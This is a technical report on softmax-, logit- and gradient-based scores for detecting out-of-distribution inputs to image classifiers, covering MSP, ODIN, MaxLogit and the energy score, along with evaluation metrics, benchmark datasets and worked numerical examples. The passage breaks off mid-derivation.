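# Logit-based and gradient-based scores for out-of-distribution detection, from softmax confidence to GradNorm

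## The detection problem and what a trained classifier provides

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for ten kinds of object assigns one of those ten to any input, including a house number, a patch of gravel or random noise. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). All other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), and they usually belong to none of the classes.

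Many detectors use a trained classifier to compute a single number for each input, which scores how familiar the input is. The oldest scores use only the network's outputs. Others use gradients, which measure how fast some quantity computed from the output changes as the network's weights change. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, the best known gradient score.

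The problem goes by several names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces all of them to the failure of the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Open-set recognition has practically the same aim as OOD detection, but its tests usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown. Novelty detection is the extreme case with a single known class. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain some of the abnormal cases.

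### From an image to class probabilities

In an image classifier with C classes, most of the layers turn the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. In many networks the entries of h cannot be negative, because the preceding layers apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 such features.

The last layer is linear. For each class c it holds one weight per feature, collected in a vector w_c, and a constant b_c. It computes

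f_c = w_c · h + b_c

The results f_1 to f_C are the logits. They can take any value, and a larger logit means more support for that class relative to the others. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

The softmax probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The predicted class has the largest logit and therefore the largest probability. Training adjusts the weights in all layers to give the correct class a high probability on the training images.

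### Why the output is confident on unfamiliar inputs

Softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". The output could still indicate an unfamiliar input by giving each of the C classes the same probability, 1/C. This seldom happens, partly because the softmax exponentiates the logits. A difference of 5 between two logits becomes a ratio of about 148 between their probabilities, so modest differences in the logits give lopsided outputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the predicted class got an average probability of 91%.

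The training objective rewards features that separate the known classes from one another, but not features that would separate them from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs, the output will be confident, however little the airplane resembles either animal. They also trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors largely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell the two apart. A detector based on distances between feature vectors did barely better than chance.

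Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's softmax confidence towards 1. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, its path crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same rates throughout a region.

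The theorem does not strictly apply to real images, because pixel values are bounded and so α cannot grow without limit. Even so, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Hein and colleagues had to multiply noise images by a median factor of only 8.1 to reach 99.9% confidence. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, 99.9% of them still had a confidence above 95%.

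The results are less extreme on natural images. The same network gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. An average of 0.800 is far too high for images that belong to none of the classes, but it is still lower than 0.949, and a detector relies on gaps of this kind.

### What a detector adds

A detector consists of a score S(x) and a threshold γ. If S(x) is at least γ, the system accepts the input and uses the classifier's prediction; otherwise, it flags the input. In this report, a higher score always means that the input is more likely to be in-distribution (ID), although some authors use the opposite sign. What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a human, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction.

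A score is post-hoc if it needs only the finished classifier and no retraining. Someone who downloads a trained network can therefore add a detector without changing the network's predictions on the inputs the detector accepts.

Practitioners usually set the threshold γ using ID data alone, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that might arrive. They score a set of ID inputs and choose γ so that 95% of them pass, which means the detector wrongly flags about 5% of ID inputs. The share of OOD inputs that pass depends on which ones arrive and has to be measured.

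### A new class or a new appearance

An input can differ from the training data in two ways, which call for opposite responses. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from training, like the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog classifier. Every label the network can give is wrong, so the detector should flag the input. In a covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

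Most work on OOD detection counts the second kind as ID. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) state this convention in *COOkeD*: an input is ID as long as there is no semantic shift, because the classifier should be able to label it. A blurred photo of a dog is therefore ID. The convention fits the word "distribution" a little awkwardly, since the distribution of images has changed, and an engineer responsible for a car might well want a warning when night falls. But there is good reason not to expect that warning from a classifier's outputs. As Li and colleagues point out, designers build networks and augment training data so that predictions stay the same under such changes.

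*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition that fits the semantic case. One joint distribution over inputs and labels is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. For example, pictures of cars labelled "car" are OOD relative to a dataset of labelled animals. Experiments use a simpler rule, under which an image is OOD if its true label is not one of the classifier's classes.

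### Measuring a score: FPR95 and AUROC

Two metrics appear in nearly every comparison. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets 95%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

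Suppose twenty ID images have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and four OOD images have the scores 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 11.5. A threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD images at 4.5 and 11.5, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. AUROC is the fraction of the 80 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. This happens in 20 pairs with the first OOD image, 19 with the second, 16 with the third and 9 with the fourth, so AUROC is 64/80, or 80%.

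FPR95 and AUROC can change quite independently. If the score of the OOD image at 4.5 drops to 1.5, it falls below the threshold and FPR95 halves to 25%, while AUROC rises from 80% to about 84%. If the image at 11.5 rises to 19.5, AUROC falls to 70% but FPR95 stays the same, because the detector was already accepting that image. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs because they set the threshold.

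Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, and the choice changes the false positive rate but not AUROC. The definitions above treat ID as positive, as do Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, catching all four OOD images means flagging eleven of the twenty ID images, so the rate is 55% instead of 50%.

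### The usual test sets

Researchers use other public datasets to stand in for unknown inputs. The ID dataset is most often CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or ImageNet-1K, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, a standard OOD set is SVHN, the house-number photographs mentioned above. For ImageNet, Huang and Li (2021) assembled four OOD sets in *MOS*, which Huang, Geng and Li then used to test GradNorm.

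| OOD set for ImageNet | Content | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene types, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 |
| Places | 50 scene types | 10,000 |
| Textures | surface patterns, such as stripes | 5,640 |

The move to ImageNet made the task much harder. Huang and Li trained one architecture on subsets of ImageNet of different sizes and used the largest softmax probability as the score. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

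Huang and Li picked categories they judged absent from ImageNet, but many of the images contain ImageNet objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets. Excluding unclear cases, they found an object from an ImageNet class in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Some of the categories themselves overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images include an ImageNet object incidentally, such as a Textures image in which the stripes belong to a zebra.

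This flaw is especially serious for Places. A flawless detector that accepts 95% of images with a known object would accept about 57% of that set, and the experimenter would count all of those as errors. A network that recognizes the hay would also get a worse result than one that misses it. They did not survey SUN, though its scenes resemble those of Places. As a replacement, they built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by eye for ImageNet objects. Older FPR95 figures on Places and Textures are best read as comparisons between scores on the same images, and even then with some care.

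Researchers also sort OOD sets by difficulty into near-OOD, whose images resemble the training classes and are hard to detect, and far-OOD, whose images differ plainly and are easier to detect. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near, since it shows other everyday objects and comes from the same parent collection of images. They count SVHN and Textures as far. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that closeness in meaning is hard to judge, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. This put NINCO in the near group and iNaturalist and Textures in the far group. They also note that most of the OOD sets in earlier papers would count as far, so much of the published progress concerns the easier cases.

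### Three inputs to follow

A very small classifier is enough to show how the scores behave. It has three classes and four non-negative features, h = (h0, h1, h2, h3). The logit of class c is h0 + h_c, so h0 raises all three logits equally, while h1, h2 and h3 each raise the logit of only one class.

| Input | Kind of image | Features h | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear ID image | (2, 8, 2, 0) | (10, 4, 2) |
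| B | OOD image | (0, 8, 2, 0) | (8, 2, 0) |
| C | ID image of an ambiguous class | (8, 2, 1, 0) | (10, 9, 8) |

For input A, the first logit is 2 + 8 = 10, the second is 2 + 2 = 4 and the third is 2 + 0 = 2. Input B has the same class-specific features as A but lacks the shared one, so each of its logits is 2 lower and the gaps between them are unchanged. Input C has a strong shared feature and weak class-specific features, so its three logits are high and close together. The classifier predicts class 1 for all three inputs, but a good detector would accept A and C and flag B.

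The numbers are invented and chosen so that reasonable scores give conflicting results. They are not evidence for or against any score, because a different choice of B could make almost any score look good or bad.

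## The largest softmax probability as a score

The simplest score to try on the inputs A, B and C is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class:

MSP(x) = max(p_1, …, p_C)

This maximum softmax probability, or MSP, ranges from 1/C, when every class has the same probability, to 1. It requires no computation beyond the ordinary pass through the network, and the user chooses only the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline that they hoped others would surpass. Salehi and colleagues credit that paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", and in 2021 they still considered its baseline hard to beat.

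### The first tests of the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the score to tell a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on ordinary test data, and to tell ID inputs from OOD inputs. They tested it on images, text and speech. The table gives a selection of the OOD results, and its last column shows the average probability of the predicted class on the OOD inputs.

| ID data | OOD data | AUROC | Average MSP on OOD inputs |
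|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | printed characters | 85% | 92% |
| Film reviews | product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Newspaper sentences | tweets | 80% | 81% |
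| Newspaper sentences | weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| English speech | the same with street noise | 100% | 52% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% | 64% |

Read literally, the digit classifier's probability of 91% for Gaussian noise means that the noise is almost certainly a digit. The AUROC is still 90% because real digits mostly get an even higher probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading the probability as a direct measure of confidence. Their results on ID data also support this warning, since the CIFAR-10 images their classifier got wrong had an average probability of 80%.

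According to their general description, these tests used only correctly classified examples as ID data, which improves the results because misclassified examples tend to have low probabilities. Under the convention of later work, several of the OOD sets would count as covariate shift because the classes stay the same. A product review is still positive or negative, and a noun in a tweet is still a noun. The newsgroup and news-subject tests do involve new classes, and their results range from 75% to 95%.

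In the first speech experiment, background noise more than doubled the errors of a recurrent network, and MSP's AUROC was between 98% and 100% for every kind of noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel then tried a different network, whose error rate hardly changed under noise (29.7% without it, 30.4% with it). MSP's AUROC was only 70% with car noise and 68% with restaurant noise. The networks differ in other ways, but the likely reason is that the noise no longer disrupted the classifier. An extra module, which they trained to recognise artificially distorted recordings, raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, so the information needed to detect the noise was available but did not show up in the softmax output.

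They also tried the KL divergence between the softmax output and the uniform distribution, which measures how far the output is from giving all classes equal probability. Its results correlated strongly with those of MSP. Five years later, GradNorm took the gradient of a similar divergence.

### Confident errors and ambiguous images

For input A, the probability of class 1 is e^10 / (e^10 + e^4 + e^2). The other two inputs work the same way.

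| Input | Logits | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | (10, 4, 2) | 0.997 |
| B, OOD image | (8, 2, 0) | 0.997 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | (10, 9, 8) | 0.665 |

No threshold gives the right answer for all three, because any threshold high enough to flag B also flags the other two, including C, which should be accepted.

Input B is a confident error. Its logits are each 2 lower than A's, but subtracting the same number from every logit divides every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, describe the problem in terms of conditional probability. A softmax output is the probability of a class given that the input belongs to the training domain at all:

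P(class | ID, x) = P(class and ID | x) / P(ID | x)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has only a 0.1 chance of being ID, and a 0.09 chance of being both ID and a cat. The classifier is trained to estimate the probability of each class given that the image is ID, so it should output 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 for "cat". That output would be correct, but it couldn't be used to tell that the image has only a 0.1 chance of being ID.

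Input C has the opposite problem. It belongs to a known class, but the classifier cannot tell which, so the score drops as it would for an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues describe this as confusing uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. Statisticians call label uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from classes that really overlap, as with a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, and they call uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data epistemic. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point about the entropy of the output, another common measure of its spread, which can be high for both ambiguous ID images and OOD images. The paper notes that this matters most for data that nobody has cleaned of ambiguous cases, and illustrates it with a set of digits called Dirty-MNIST.

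A low score for C is useful for catching wrong predictions, but it hurts OOD detection. If the probability of 0.665 is accurate, the prediction is wrong about one time in three, and a cautious user would want to know that. MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions well, and Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 93% for this task on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. In OOD detection, ambiguous ID images cause two problems. The detector flags some of them by mistake, and the rest lower the threshold, because it has to accept 95% of ID images. A threshold low enough to accept C also accepts every OOD image whose largest softmax probability is above 0.665.

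### Why it works as well as it does

Given these two problems, an AUROC of 95% needs an explanation. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROCs from 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures, and notes that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

In their explanation, training tunes the features in the last layers to the patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those patterns at full strength or in the usual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be smaller or to point in an unusual direction. A smaller feature vector brings the logits closer together (leaving aside the constants b_c), which lowers the largest probability. An unusual direction also lowers it if the weight vectors w_c are spread evenly, as they roughly are in trained networks.

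Pearce and colleagues tested the second part by fixing the last layer's weights in various arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three classes of handwritten digits. All the arrangements gave a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but only the evenly spread weights, and weights left free to train, gave a high AUROC with pictures of clothing as the out-of-distribution data.

All of this is a tendency that nothing in training enforces. It fails for the image in input B because B's class-specific features are exactly as strong as A's.

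### ODIN, step 1: a high temperature

Liang and colleagues kept the softmax probability as the score but changed how to compute it. Their method, ODIN (short for "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks"), has two settings, a temperature T and a step size ε. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network, divide all the logits by T, and compute the softmax probability of the predicted class.
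2. Compute how that probability would change with each pixel value, and move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises it.
3. Run the altered image through the network, divide by T again, and use the largest probability as the score.

The class prediction still comes from the original image, so the classifier's accuracy does not change. Computing the score takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one forward pass for MSP.

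Writing f_max for the largest logit, the probability at temperature T is

S(x; T) = 1 / Σ_i exp(−(f_max − f_i)/T)

When T is large, all the exponents are close to zero, and exp(−u) is approximately 1 − u. The sum is then approximately C − (1/T) Σ_i (f_max − f_i). The gaps f_max − f_i add up to C times the difference between the largest logit and the mean logit, f_mean. Substituting this and expanding once more gives

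S(x; T) ≈ 1/C + (f_max − f_mean) / (C·T)

At a high temperature, the score ranks inputs by their largest logit minus their mean logit, because the number of classes and the temperature are the same for every input.

| Input | Largest logit | Mean logit | Difference | Score at T = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 0.3349 |
| B | 8 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 0.3349 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.3337 |

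All the scores are now close to 1/3. That does not matter for ranking, but it means they can't be read as probabilities of being right. Huang and colleagues make this point when they contrast ODIN with calibration, which also uses a temperature, but to make the stated confidence match the actual accuracy.

A and B tie at every temperature, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. C still has the lowest score at T = 1000. Separating A from B requires a score that also reflects the overall level of the logits, such as the maximum logit or the energy score.

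A high temperature can help only when there are more than two classes. With two, there is a single gap between the logits, and a larger gap gives a higher score at any temperature. With more classes, the temperature changes how much each gap between the largest logit and the others counts. At T = 1, the exponential makes the gap to the second-largest logit dominate, whereas at a high temperature all the gaps count equally.

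Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a dog from CIFAR-10. Its logit for "dog" was close to the one for "cat" but far above those for "car" and "truck". An OOD image also had one large logit, but its remaining logits were close together. As a made-up example of how this can reverse a ranking, suppose the dog's largest logit exceeds the other two by 5 and 15, while the OOD image's exceeds both others by 6. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.993 and the OOD image 0.995, so the OOD image wrongly ranks higher. The largest logit minus the mean is 6.67 for the dog and 4 for the OOD image, so a high temperature puts them in the right order.

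Raising T brings little further benefit once the approximation holds. In their experiments, values above about 100 made little further difference, and they prove that the detection error converges to a constant as T grows.

### ODIN, step 2: a small change to the input

The second step borrows from adversarial examples, images that someone has altered very slightly in order to make a classifier fail. An attacker computes the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel so as to lower it. ODIN moves the pixels the other way, to raise the probability of whichever class the network already predicts, and so it needs no label:

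x' = x + ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to x

Only the sign of each entry of g is used, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down. To first order, the change in log S is the sum over pixels of the gradient times the movement. For pixel i this is g_i · ε · sign(g_i), which equals ε|g_i|. Adding up all the pixels gives

log S(x'; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖g‖_1

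where ‖g‖_1 is the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Every image gets a bonus proportional to how sensitive its score is to the pixels.

The bonus helps only if ID images get more of it than OOD images. Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than most of the OOD images. This also held when they compared ID and OOD images with the same softmax score, so the gradient adds information that the original score lacks. They did not prove that this must always hold. The step size ε also has to be small. When it is large, the first-order approximation breaks down, and detection got worse in their experiments.

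The two steps combine neatly. Let m(x) be the largest logit minus the mean logit. At a high temperature, log S is approximately a constant plus m(x)/T, so its gradient is that of m divided by T. ODIN therefore ranks images by approximately

m(x) + ε · ‖∇m(x)‖_1

The small three-class classifier takes features rather than pixels as input, so the second term cannot be computed for it. But suppose that the gradient norm were 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, and that ε were 0.0014, a value that Liang and colleagues often used. A would score 4.67 + 2.8 = 7.47 and B would score 4.67 + 1.4 = 6.07, which would break the tie. C, with the same norm as A, would score 3.8 and remain below B. If the norms of A and B were swapped, ODIN would rank the OOD image first.

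ODIN thus used gradients for OOD detection in 2017, though indirectly. The gradient norm affects its score only through the rise in probability that the altered pixels cause. ODIN also differentiates with respect to the input, whereas GradNorm differentiates with respect to the network's weights.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues compared ODIN with MSP on the same trained networks. The table shows FPR95 for DenseNet, a 100-layer image network. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN contains photographs of ten types of scene.

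| Training data | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 83.3% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

These improvements are very large for a method that does not change the network, but their size varies by network. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 for the cropped TinyImageNet images fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%.

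They also depend much more strongly on the OOD images. ODIN gained little or nothing between the two CIFAR datasets, whose images look alike. In another test, Liang and colleagues trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as OOD, and ODIN reduced FPR95 from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### Tuning on the data to be detected

The main objection to these numbers is that Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using examples from each OOD dataset they tested on, and in deployment nobody has such examples in advance. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested on the rest of the dataset.

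They had anticipated the objection and checked it by tuning on one OOD dataset and testing on the others. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, most choices gave identical results, except the cropped LSUN images, where the best ε was 0 instead of 0.0014. Tuning on those images roughly doubled FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet images, from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far below MSP's 40.7%. They concluded that the choice of tuning data seemed unimportant. That is fair for the datasets they checked, but these were all cropped or shrunk photographs or plain noise, so tuning on one of them prepared the detector reasonably well for the others.

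Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, chose each detector's settings and threshold on one OOD dataset, measured its accuracy on a different one, and averaged over 308 combinations of datasets. To show why the test dataset should be different, they included an ordinary binary classifier trained to tell the ID data from the first OOD dataset. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on the datasets it was trained on but averaged 68% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. ODIN was more accurate than the alternatives on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%.

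Hsu and colleagues removed the OOD data from the tuning. They fixed T at 1000 and chose the ε that most increased the average score on ID images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data, FPR95 was 51.3%, compared with 13.8% for ODIN tuned on SVHN. The comparison is imperfect because they copied the tuned figures from another paper. On CIFAR-100, the version tuned without OOD data did better on two of the three OOD sets. Access to OOD data can hardly explain that result, so the networks or the search ranges must have differed.

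Their comparison with MSP avoids this problem because it used the same networks for both scores. ODIN without OOD tuning had a higher AUROC than MSP on all eight OOD sets when the ID data was CIFAR-100, but a lower AUROC on five of the eight when it was CIFAR-10.

They also experimented with DomainNet, which has pictures of the same 345 classes in different styles. They trained a classifier on photographs of about half the classes. ODIN raised AUROC from 78.8% to 96.4% for detecting quick sketches of those same classes, but lowered it from 75.1% to 69.9% for detecting photographs of the other classes. ODIN therefore got better at detecting a change of appearance, which most work on OOD detection counts as ID, and worse at detecting new classes.

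T is easier to choose than ε, since 1000 is a reasonable default. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) finds no principled way of choosing ε without OOD samples. For CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on SVHN, the best ε for a network trained on all the data gave very poor results for one trained on a tenth of it, and vice versa. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) found that ODIN's AUROC varied with the dataset used for tuning. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) shows that newer detectors also depend on the tuning set, which can change even how several of them rank.

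Huang and colleagues found that changing the input did not improve detection on ImageNet, so they set ε = 0 when they compared ODIN with GradNorm. Their version of ODIN therefore uses only the temperature and no gradient, and with T = 1000 its score is in effect the largest logit minus the mean logit. ODIN's advantage over MSP is also much smaller at this scale. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists an average AUROC over five OOD sets of 83.6% for ODIN, 83.4% for temperature scaling alone and 81.6% for MSP.

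## The maximum logit and the energy score

Inputs A and B tie under every score computed from softmax probabilities, which depend on the gaps between the logits but not on their overall level. Two simple scores keep the level by working with the logits directly. MaxLogit is the largest logit, and the energy score combines all of them:

MaxLogit(x) = max(f_1, …, f_C)

Energy(x) = T · log(exp(f_1/T) + … + exp(f_C/T))

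Both scores need only one forward pass, and T is normally 1. The word "energy" comes from physics by way of energy-based models, which assign low energy to likely inputs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the score for this task. It defines the energy as the negative of the formula above, so a low energy means a high energy score.

### A soft version of the maximum

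At T = 1, the sum inside the logarithm is at least its largest term, exp(f_max), and at most C times that term. Taking logarithms gives

f_max ≤ Energy ≤ f_max + log C

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) gives the bound for any temperature T, with T · log C on the right-hand side. The energy score reaches the upper limit when all the logits are equal. Log C is 2.3 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.9 for ImageNet's thousand, so the two scores can differ more on ImageNet.

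The exact difference between them turns out to be a familiar quantity. MSP is exp(f_max) divided by the sum of the exponentials, so

log MSP = f_max − Energy

The energy score equals MaxLogit minus log MSP. Because log MSP is never positive, subtracting it adds an amount to MaxLogit that is close to zero for a confident output and grows as the probability spreads over more classes.

| Input | Logits | MaxLogit | Energy | log MSP |
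|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | (10, 4, 2) | 10 | 10.00 | −0.003 |
| B, OOD image | (8, 2, 0) | 8 | 8.00 | −0.003 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | (10, 9, 8) | 10 | 10.41 | −0.408 |

B has the lowest value under both scores, and a threshold of 9 accepts A and C and flags B. No MSP threshold could do this. The energy score also ranks the ambiguous image above the clear one. This is harmless here but carries a risk, because an OOD image with the logits (9, 9, 9) would have an energy score of 10.10, above A's, even though the classifier gives all three classes equal probability. Its MaxLogit would be 9 and its MSP 0.33, both below A's.

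As the temperature T approaches 0, so does T · log C, and the bounds force the energy score towards the largest logit. When T is large, exp(f_i/T) is approximately 1 + f_i/T, and the score becomes approximately T · log C plus the mean logit. A high temperature therefore gives all logits about equal weight in the energy score, whereas in ODIN it gives the largest logit minus the mean. Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that FPR95 rose as they increased T from 1 to 1000, and they recommend leaving it at 1.

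The mean logit also performed poorly in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019), which tested it on networks that can assign several labels to one image. Its AUROC was 47.9% on one dataset and 55.5% on another, close to chance, while MaxLogit reached 90.9% and 90.3%.

### Many similar classes

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit to address a problem with MSP on large sets of classes. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes look alike, unlike the ten fairly distinct classes of CIFAR-10. A classifier may recognise an object as one of several similar kinds and divide the probability between them. MSP is then low, as it is for input C, but the largest logit can stay high when a similar class also has a high logit.

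The results fit this account. On CIFAR-10, MSP and MaxLogit had nearly the same average AUROC, at 90.08% and 90.22%. For a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the average was 76.0% with MSP and 85.8% with MaxLogit.

| OOD images for the Places365 classifier | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| Noise with only extreme pixel values | 89% | 93% |
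| Computer-generated blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places69, scenes of other types | 61% | 64% |
| Mean | 76.0% | 85.8% |

Much of that average gain comes from the blobs. On Places69, the only set that contains new scene classes, MaxLogit gained 3 points but remained a weak detector. With ImageNet as the ID data, it gained 7 points on Textures, 4 on Places365 and 2 on another set of scenes, but lost 1 point on the blobs.

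To check their explanation, Hendrycks and colleagues built a second score that allows for similar classes without using the overall level of the logits. For each class, they averaged the softmax outputs of the validation images that the network assigned to it, which gives a template of how the probability usually spreads. The score for a new image depends on the KL divergence between its softmax output and the closest template. It averaged 85.8% on Places365, the same as MaxLogit, and 88.7% on ImageNet, slightly above MaxLogit's 87.2%. These results support the argument about similar classes. They also show that a score can make up most of MSP's deficit without using the overall level of the logits, although this one needs ID images to build its templates.

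MaxLogit suits two other settings in which softmax probabilities are awkward. One is networks that assign several labels to an image. A photograph may contain both a dog and a sofa, but with a softmax, a higher probability for one label leaves less for the other. Applying a softmax to such a network lowered AUROC by 19.6 points on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

The other setting is detecting unfamiliar objects in street scenes, where the network classifies every pixel. MSP tends to flag the outlines of ordinary objects, because pixels there are hard to assign to one of the two adjoining classes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class's logit falls as the other's rises at these boundaries, so the maximum stays much the same. MaxLogit still flagged some outlines, but fewer than MSP did. It raised AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on simulated streets and from 87.7% to 92.6% on real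 ones.

### Does the subtraction remove useful signal?

Liu and colleagues use the identity above to argue for the energy score. ID images tend to have both a higher largest logit and a higher energy score than OOD images. Log MSP subtracts the energy score from the largest logit, so these two differences partly cancel. They conclude that MSP is a biased score, unsuitable for OOD detection.

They illustrate the point with two images and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image had a softmax confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while a house number from SVHN had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. Since log 0.99 is about −0.01, the identity implies that the house number's largest logit was about 7.10, so MaxLogit would have separated the pair equally well. The example shows that the logits' level is useful, but not that energy is better than MaxLogit. It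 is also a single pair, chosen as an illustration.

Why should ID images have a high energy score in the first place? Liu and colleagues point to the training loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Consider one training image and treat its logits as free to move. A small step of size η that reduces the loss raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by η · p_j. The energy score changes by p_j for each unit of change in logit j, so its total change is

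η · [p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{j≠y} p_j²]

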